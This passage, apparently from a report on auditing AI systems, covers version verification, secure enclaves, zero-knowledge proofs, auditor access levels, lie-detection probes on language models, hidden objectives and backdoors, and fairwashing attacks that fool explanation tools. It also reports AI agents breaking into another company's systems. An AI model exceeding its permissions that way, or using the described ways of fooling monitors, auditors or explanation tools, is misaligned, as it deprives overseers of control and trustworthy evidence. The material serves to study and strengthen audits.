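This would tell the hiring-tool vendor what it is building on, but it leaves gaps for an auditor. The list has no explicit item for training objectives, red-teaming results or advance notice of changes. The supplier must keep its documentation up to date, but it could do that without warning a customer before the model changes. A confidentiality clause in the supply contract may also prevent the vendor from showing the information to anyone else.

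Downloading a model solves part of the problem, because the vendor holds the file and the supplier cannot alter it remotely, but it rarely reveals where the training data came from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The documentation duties in Annexes XI and XII also have an exception for some open-source models, as the code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) notes.

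If the supplier won't help, the auditor can still test the finished product and state what remains unknown. For example, the auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name to see whether the tool treats some groups worse. Without the supplier's records, however, the auditor may not be able to tell whether any bias came from the original model or from the vendor's own training.

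### Matching the tested version to the deployed one

Even a vendor with complete documentation may serve a different model from the one it documented. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the provider of a closed model could save money without telling customers: it could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, cut the amount of reasoning, return a stored answer to a similar question, or use a quantized copy, which stores the weights with less precision. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text of the answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-teaming can't verify that the model being served is the expected one either.

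The usual evidence is a version log. For each release, it should record the date, the model, the prompt, the filters, the tools and permissions, and which customers received it. Annex IV requires the version of the system, its relation to earlier versions and a description of relevant changes over its lifetime. A vendor could rewrite an ordinary log before an audit. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tamper-evident logs, which reveal later edits but can't prevent false initial entries.

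An auditor can use a cryptographic hash to check whether the model customers use has the same weights as the one that was tested. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and finding a different file that gives it is practically impossible. The testers record the hash of the weights when they run their tests, and the auditor later computes it again on the server that customers use. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical. If they don't, the auditor knows that something changed but not whether the change matters.

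The vendor should hash the prompt, filter and permission files too. In the email example, the hash of the weights would have been the same before and after the change that made the tool dangerous.

Even if the file on the server matches the tested version, the answers may come from a different file, so the auditor can pick past answers at random and have the vendor reproduce them with the tested version. Song notes that methods based on rerunning the model work when the checker has the weights, the full input and the random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices). Ordinary customers of a closed model have only their own part of the input, but an auditor on the vendor's premises could have all three. For a product like the hiring tool, a dated log, hashes that the auditor computes and a random sample of reruns are probably enough.

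### Attestation by secure hardware

Stronger methods are useful when the vendor won't show the auditor its model, or the auditor won't show the vendor its tests. One option is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware isolates and encrypts this part of the computer so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. Through remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software the enclave loaded, and an outsider can check the signature without visiting the machine.

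Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses this to connect an audit to the product that customers later use. It works as follows:

1. An enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement linking the key to that software, and anyone who plans to send the enclave a secret file checks the statement first.
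2. The vendor sends its model in encrypted form. If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the first enclave makes a quantized copy, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other.
3. A fresh enclave receives the model from the vendor and the test code and data from the auditor, all encrypted. Neither party can read the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result. A signed statement in a public log links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.
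5. When a customer later uses the product, another enclave hashes the model that the vendor loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its result.

The prototype ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a quantized version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, or GPU, without one. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive and about 110 times slower. The paper's conclusion puts the overhead at 21.7 times, but in its cost figures that is the ratio between an ordinary CPU without an enclave and the GPU. Adding the enclave roughly doubles the CPU cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves to have an overhead of as little as five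 times.

Everyone still has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence also depends on how well the enclave works and how current the list of approved software is. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from different makers and let readers choose which to trust, but then one broken enclave could leak the model or the tests.

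The signed statements also cannot prove that a quantized copy behaves like the original. The copy in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on the GPU, although that version could take in more text at once. The scheme cannot show that the tests were good, either. Because the enclave releases only an overall result, the auditor has no transcripts to check for grading errors or signs that the model recognized the test. The guarantee does not cover anything outside the enclave, such as an email service with overly broad permissions.

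Use in real audits is still limited. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried a similar arrangement with enclaves on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The vendor publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then send an answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the customer's software checks that the commitment matches the model identity the vendor announced, and it checks a separate proof for each layer.

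These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. A proof took 388 seconds to make and about 2 seconds to check. A language model normally runs once for every token it writes, so longer answers take longer to prove. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

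The lighter method that *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a computation and 12 to check the proof. However, each proof contains some of the model's weights and activations, which a vendor may not want to disclose.

Song's system also saves work by checking only a random sample of the computation. It still took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, though verifying the proof took only about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet established that this fastest version keeps the vendor's information secret.

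Song acknowledges that, at the system's default settings, a provider could skip nearly half of the computation, or replace nearly half of the generated tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% means each proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. The system is designed to catch cruder cheating, such as using a cheaper model for a whole answer. It can't establish that information from outside tools is true.

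Researchers are developing similar proofs for claims about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the parts of the computation it covers takes about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion parameters. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so at that speed an auditor could check only a tiny sample.

### How much developers disclose

Most developers publish little of the information in the first table. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

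| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Change log | 13 |
| Protocol for naming and retiring versions | 7 at most |
| Models from which this one derives | 7 |
| Training stages and objectives | About half |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Computing power for the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

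The last row matters for interpreting the test results in the previous section, because a model that saw benchmark questions during training may score well from memory. No company published enough for a reader to rule this out. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero in the category covering basic facts about the model, such as its size. Commercial pressure explains some of the secrecy, but IBM's score suggests that much of it is a choice. Releasing the weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, places three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, in the bottom half.

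The average fell from 58 in 2024, partly because Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index covers the developers' main models as of May 2025, and newer documentation may differ. It leaves out companies that only build products on those models, such as the hiring-tool vendor. In some cases, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. The index's main limitation is that it measures only what companies publish, and an auditor may receive much more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that developers increasingly share information this way. A low score is therefore a reason to ask the developer for unpublished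 documentation, which may still exist.

### When an audit's conclusion should lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification state the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changes materially, the certification should be flagged or downgraded until somebody reviews it. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be. Canceling the whole audit after every update would make audits of fast-changing products useless, so it makes sense to withdraw only the conclusions that relied on what changed. For the hiring tool, that would mean:

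- **New weights:** All test results lapse, whether the vendor retrained the model or its supplier replaced it.
- **A quantized copy:** Test results are suspended until a rerun of a sample shows that scores and safeguards have held up.
- **A new tool or wider permission:** Conclusions about what an attacker could achieve lapse. Those about the accuracy of the rankings may stand if the model still sees the same input.
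- **A different prompt, filter or retrieval source:** The vendor reruns every test that depended on it, including the attacks that a filter used to block.
- **A new use:** Results for office jobs in English don't carry over to apprenticeships or to applications in Polish.
- **A new attack:** Conclusions about resistance to manipulation may lapse even though the product is the same.

Annex IV requires providers to describe the changes they plan to make to a system. The auditor and the vendor can use this description to agree beforehand which updates need only a rerun of the existing tests and which need a new review.

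How often to check each part of a system depends on how quickly it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor settings and behavior continuously. Monitoring is harder when the vendor rents its model from a supplier that can change it without notice. The vendor can try to negotiate advance warning or a fixed version. If it gets neither, the audit report should have an early expiry date.

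## How much access to the model an audit needs

Hashes and version logs can show that the model under test is the one customers use, but they don't determine how much access to its internals the auditor needs. Vendors generally want to keep that access to a minimum. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. They argue in their 2024 paper that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and much of the later work on the subject starts from that paper.

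### What an auditor can do from the inside

With black-box access, an auditor can prove that a flaw exists by finding an input that triggers it, but failing to find one doesn't prove there is no flaw, however many inputs the auditor tries.

Access to the model's internals makes the search much more efficient. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess an input, look at the result and guess again. With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the input or the network would change the output. A program can follow these gradients toward the forbidden result. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

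Gradient methods also find different flaws. People and black-box programs mostly find tricks in ordinary language, while gradient methods can find strings that look like gibberish, such as a line of random-looking characters at the foot of a CV. A human tester would be very unlikely to think of one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods, especially handwritten prompts, are competitive for attacking language models, so an auditor would ideally use both kinds of method.

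Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that the developer has suppressed. Several studies cited in the paper found that training a language model on a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of its built-in protection. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can learn what someone who stole its weights could make it do.

The internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal can, with queries alone, only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If no such program succeeds, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, because the activations don't seem to contain that information. The same test could look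 for an applicant's sex in the activations of the hiring tool. Finding it there would be weaker evidence, since the activations can contain information that the model doesn't use in the ranking. A failure to find it could also mean that the auditor's program was too weak.

Audits still need black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that it is the necessary minimum, because outputs show how a particular system would behave in practice and the method works on any kind of model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see real-world behavior that may not appear in controlled tests. It also notes that companies' growing secrecy pushes auditors toward black-box methods, whereas anyone can independently evaluate an openly released model.

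The 2024 argument has held up fairly well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats that output-only testing is insufficient and cites newer evidence that it misses risks. It also notes that deeper access may raise security concerns for developers. But Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and didn't measure how much each additional kind of access improves an audit.

### The search for a hidden objective

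Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025 with an auditing game, in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's summary in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team with only API access, meaning it could only send the model ordinary queries through software, did not.

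This is good evidence that queries can miss something important, but it doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. The successful team had two advantages, and a vendor could disclose one of them, the training data, without giving access to the weights. Teams also differ in skill and luck, so a single game can't show how large the advantage usually is.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

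Goyal and colleagues set out to measure the value of access more precisely, and to compare it with two other things an auditor might ask for: more data and more computing power. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose an audit question and build or collect cases for which they already know the right answer.
2. They train a "probe", a small neural network that plays the auditor. It receives what an auditor would receive and gives an answer.
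3. They vary how much of the model's internals the probe can see, how many queries it gets, and how large the probe itself is. Its size, in parameters, stands for computing power.
4. For each combination, they train the probe 64 times with different random choices and score it on cases that it did not see in training.
5. They look for combinations that give equally good audits. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

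They applied this to three tasks. In the table, each level of access includes the ones before it, and the hidden layers start with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find out | How far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the real response to a query or the response to a different input | Whether a model's reply is a lie |
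| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion) |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
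| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

A classifier here is a model that outputs yes or no. Its raw score is the number that output is based on, and shows the model's confidence.

### Fairness: queries matter more than internals

In the fairness task, the probe has to estimate discrimination, measured as the difference between two groups' selection rates. If a hiring tool would invite 40% of men and 30% of women to an interview, the difference is 0.10.

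Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The main limit is how many outputs the auditor can collect.

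An auditor who can test only a few CVs can't reliably measure the hiring tool's gap between groups, and seeing the hidden layers would do little to help. Suppose the auditor submits 50 CVs from each group and the tool's true invitation rates are around 40%. By chance alone, the measured gap will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gap in the example. With 5,000 CVs from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point.

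This applies only to the size of the gap. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning, which might show up with a different pool of applicants. An auditor who wants to know what causes a gap they have found also has a better reason to ask for the model's internals and training data.

### What AUROC measures

The other two tasks use a score called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the lie higher scores 1.

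A detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong most of the times it flags a lie, if lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.96. If 100 of a model's 10,000 replies are lies, the detector flags 90 of them along with 990 honest replies, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. An auditor could use this detector to choose which transcripts to read, but not to accuse a vendor.

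### Manipulated responses: outputs alone reveal nothing

In the manipulation task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. With a hiring tool, for example, the auditor might send a CV that the tool would reject, and the vendor would return the result for a similar CV that the tool would accept.

To make the substitution hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues looked for inputs that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and picked the one closest to the original. When the probe had only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which input produced it.

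Deeper access helped. Averaged over all data amounts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input plausibly keeps details that later layers lose. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, partly because the average includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than chance. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

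Substituting the nearest input with the opposite prediction was cruder and far easier to detect. Such inputs tended to lie close to the model's dividing line between yes and no, where raw scores are near zero, so the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection. An auditor with only this much grey-box access might therefore catch a vendor that substitutes inputs carelessly but miss one that chooses them with more care.

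If an auditor suspects this kind of cheating and can run the model directly, rerunning a random sample of queries on weights with a verified hash is a more direct check than asking for activations and looking for traces of cheating. In the experiment, the developer ran the model and reported the activations along with the answer. When the auditor runs the model instead, the developer has no chance to swap the response.

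### Lies: one hidden layer helps, but the result doesn't travel

Goyal and colleagues took the transcripts for the third task from Liars' Bench, whose creators had already labeled every reply as truthful or deceptive. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. When told to deceive, Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a type of traditional cuisine. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

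The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could use | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's hidden layers scored 0.92, while a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. The second probe also had word probabilities, which many auditors don't get. With the reply text alone, the score was 0.86. Access to the five deeper layers added very little, and so did more computing power. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. On these figures, an auditor should press hard for one hidden layer and be willing to give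 up the rest.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, the reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Contrary to the general pattern, extra transcripts could also make up for the missing hidden layers in Mistral. An access rule based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

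All these scores are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probes on. They also tested the probes on three other kinds, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose a wrong answer to such a question, or gave a false description of its character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind to 0.67 on the others. Results ranged from 0.87 for Qwen's denials of knowledge to 0.47 for Mistral's wrong answers, which is slightly worse than guessing.

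Deeper access sometimes lowered the score. On Llama's wrong answers, it was 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. More transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lies when the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have fitted their training examples too closely, and that they may partly have learned to recognize the instruction to lie. That instruction was given to the model but not to the probe, so the activations could carry traces of it. If so, some of the apparent benefit of the hidden layer comes from detecting an order to deceive, and the probe might miss a model that deceives without one. A vendor that offers an auditor a lie detector should have to show results on the kinds of deception that matter for its product.

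### What simulated auditors can tell real ones

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers, so they were tiny compared with a language model that reads CVs. The lie task used much larger language models, but its transcripts came from benchmarks instead of conversations with real users.

The auditors were also simulated. A probe cannot choose its next query based on the last answer, read an email or notice that an engineer seems evasive, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. Their scale also stops at activations, leaving out gradients, fine-tuning and training data, which provide much of the advantage that Casper and colleagues describe. The small benefit of deeper layers in the lie task is therefore not evidence against white-box access in general.

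The exact numbers probably won't carry over to real audits. The contrast between the tasks is more useful because it has a simple explanation. Access to the model's internals helps when the outputs lack the information the auditor needs, so a single access requirement for every audit would be hard to justify.

### Access Levels 1 to 3

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels specifically for outside evaluations of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. The levels are an attempt to specify what "appropriate" access means, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for it but doesn't define it. Each level in the table adds to the one before.

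| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: queries before release, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, and the filters' responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward any objective, and direct access to the filters |
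| Information | System prompt, tools, an outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | Methods of internal tests, and settings for tools and data access | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
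| When it might suit | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capabilities | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Access Level 1 is technically black-box, but it gives the evaluator a version of the model without refusal training and the option to switch off filters, which is far more access than a customer gets.

The time allowance may be the hardest part to obtain. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They describe Access Level 2 as allowing longer evaluations than Access Level 1, but give the same minimum time for both.

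In January 2026 they judged Access Level 2 to be clearly within reach for frontier companies. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information, and private arrangements may go further. Practice still lagged in September, when *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that most outside evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems. Evaluators had typically tested copies of a model through an API, which makes it hard to assess whether a company's internal safeguards are sufficient.

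Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can substitute for another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior, would remain very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator had the whole training dataset. They do allow for partial substitution. Word probabilities, for example, make results less noisy, so an evaluator who is short of time can use fewer samples. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that whether queries can replace access depends on the task. No number of queries could do so in the manipulation task, while more transcripts made up for part of the missing access in the lie task. In the fairness task, limited access made little difference to begin with.

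### AI Assurance Levels 1 to 4

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to express how far readers can trust an audit report's conclusion. They describe the cost estimates in the table as highly uncertain.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can detect | What it would probably miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions, some documents and a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
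| 2 (moderate) | Months, with grey-box access, samples of logs, and interviews across several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas that the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years, with white-box access to all models, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring system or the hardware | Perhaps several million dollars a year |
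| 4 (very high) | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps several million dollars a year |

Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives, and Assurance Levels describe how much confidence the finished audit supports. Higher assurance usually requires more access, but access alone doesn't provide it. An evaluator who spends six weeks with Access Level 3 studying a single model may learn a great deal about that model but almost nothing about the company's other systems or whether managers followed the release rules. A report on the whole company would still offer only limited assurance.

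The numbers on the two scales don't correspond either. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for possible next words in Assurance Level 1, while Charnock and colleagues class such scores as grey-box access and introduce word probabilities at Access Level 2. "High assurance" doesn't mean "very safe", since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

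Audits at Assurance Levels 1 and 2 can catch many honest mistakes, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so they would give little reassurance to someone who already suspects it of lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only Level 1 immediately achievable and expected Level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought that Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, given significant investment.

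A small company that sells hiring software could hardly afford a $300,000 audit, and the four levels aren't designed for such companies. Its auditor can still adopt the practice of stating what kinds of error or deceit the audit could have missed.

### Which questions justify which access

An auditor can best justify deeper access by naming a question they could not answer without it. The evidence above supports roughly the following requests, most of which apply to ordinary products as well as frontier models.

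| Audit question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the hiring tool favor one group? | Thousands of queries to the deployed version, with internals and training data only if the auditor needs to find the cause |
| Does a known trick still work? | Queries with the filters on, then with them off to see which part of the system stops it |
| Could a determined attacker find a new trick? | Gradients for automated attacks, alongside skilled human testers |
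| Did the vendor return the model's real responses? | Reruns by the auditor on verified weights, or raw scores and activations if the vendor refuses |
| What could a frontier model do if its safeguards failed? | A version without refusal training, and permission to fine-tune |
| Does the model have a hidden objective or a backdoor? | Weights, activations and training data |
| Does the model deceive its users? | Word probabilities and at least one hidden layer, with tests on the relevant kinds of deception |
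| What happened in an incident? | Logs, prompts and records of tool use from the time |
| Does the company follow its own release rules? | Documents and interviews, with little or no access to the model |

Requests for fine-tuning access, gradients and weights mostly suit frontier models or products where a failure could do serious harm. Vendors also worry most about leaks from these requests, although an auditor can often do the work on the vendor's servers without taking a copy of the weights.

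Investigating an incident requires a different kind of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's weights or training data. Its typical example is a company that deploys somebody else's model, as the hiring-tool vendor might. Under Casper and colleagues' definition, a grey-box auditor might have activations but no logs. An access agreement should therefore list the items the auditor will receive rather than rely on the term "grey-box".

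In practice, investigators may get less access than either definition suggests. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Records can show what an agent did, but without access to the model the researchers couldn't test whether it would do the same under slightly different conditions.

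For most ordinary products, the number of queries deserves more attention in negotiations than it usually gets. If the hiring-tool vendor limits the auditor to 100 CVs, the audit could easily miss a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women. Refusing to share activations would barely weaken the same audit.

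## Explanations of the system's behavior

With enough queries, an auditor can measure how often the hiring tool rejects men and women, but can't tell from those rates why it rejected a particular applicant. Vendors offer four different things as "explainability", and each suits a different audit question.

| What the vendor offers | How someone produces it | Audit question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
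| Description of the general logic | Engineers write down the inputs, objective and main rules, or fit a simple model that imitates the real one | What should the hiring tool take into account? |
| Input attribution | Software varies the inputs and measures how the output changes | Which parts of this CV lowered its rank the most? |
| Written reasoning | A language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer | Did the model mention the hidden text before it ranked the CV? |
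| Findings from activations | Researchers or programs analyze the values inside the network | Does the network register something that the model never mentions? |

A description of a system's logic can fully explain a simple scoring formula, because the auditor can recompute any score by hand. For a neural network, such a description covers little more than what the designers intended. Point 2(b) of Annex IV to the EU AI Act requires this description for high-risk systems, but a statement like "the tool weighs skills and experience" could describe a biased tool as well as a fair one.

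### A loan decision with two inputs

Attribution methods divide the difference between two outputs among the inputs. Many use the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants with the formula 100 × (1 − debt ÷ income). An applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £20,000 scores 50. To explain this score, the vendor has to compare the applicant with another, called the baseline. If the baseline is an average applicant who earns £50,000, owes £10,000 and scores 80, the vendor has to divide a 30-point drop between income and debt.

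The calculation starts with the average applicant and switches one input at a time. Switching income first lowers the score from 80 to 75, and then switching debt lowers it to 50. In the opposite order, debt lowers the score from 80 to 60, and income lowers it from 60 to 50. An input's Shapley value is its average effect across all orders. Income therefore accounts for (5 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points of the drop, and debt for (25 + 20) ÷ 2 = 22.5.

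The vendor could equally well use the average *approved* applicant as the baseline. If that person earns £100,000 and owes £20,000, their score is also 80.

| | Baseline: average applicant | Baseline: average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 80 | 80 |
| Score after switching only income | 75 | 50 |
| Score after switching only debt | 60 | 80 |
| Applicant's score | 50 | 50 |
| **Points lost to income** | **7.5** | **30** |
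| **Points lost to debt** | **22.5** | **0** |

The model, the applicant and the size of the drop are the same, but the main reason has changed from debt to income. Both calculations are correct; they compare the applicant with different people. Paying off half the debt would raise the applicant's score from 50 to 75 whichever baseline the vendor picked, but an applicant told that debt did not lower their score would probably not think of doing so.

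With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so common tools such as SHAP estimate the averages from samples. The number of samples and the data they come from can therefore also affect the result. Even an exact attribution shows only which inputs the model used. If sex has a score of zero, the model may still rely on something correlated with it, such as gaps in employment.

### Fairwashing and fooled attribution tools

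An explanation is unfaithful if it gives a plausible reason that didn't produce the output. This can happen by accident, for example when a simple model that imitates a complex one makes the same decisions for different reasons. But much of the concern about audits comes from experiments in which researchers produced misleading explanations on purpose.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that expects an audit and wants its biased model to look fair. They trained a model on data from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people for whom the company would have to explain the decisions about them, the rate of favorable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women.

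The researchers then wrote a program that searched for short lists of if-then rules to present as explanations. It penalized lists for differing from the model's decisions, treating the sexes differently and being long. The researchers could adjust the weight of each penalty to make a list look fairer at the expense of some accuracy in matching the model. The list they chose matched the model on 90.8% of decisions, but its gap between men and women was only 5.8 points. A separate tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second for the real model and last for the list.

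The method worked less well on records of criminal defendants in Florida. The gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but the rules matched only 74.8% of the model's decisions, which should make an auditor suspicious.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fake. The researchers selected 2,634 women who had received the unfavorable prediction and whose closest comparison group showed a gap of more than 5 points. For every woman, the program found rules that gave the same decision and showed no gap in that group. An auditor who reads such explanations one at a time could find each one reasonable and miss the bias.

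Misleading explanations would be difficult to detect in practice, even by checking them on new cases. The 2019 rules matched the model slightly less well on people outside the original group, but Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations could hold up on new cases and even carry over to other models. They suggest calculating how fair or unfair an explanation could look while still matching the model closely. If that range is wide, the vendor's explanation is weak evidence of fairness.

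Attribution tools have a different weakness. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, make altered copies of a case and measure how the output changes. Many of the copies don't resemble real people (a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, say), so a model can be built to recognize them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones. The tools produced innocuous explanations even for classifiers deliberately built to discriminate by race.

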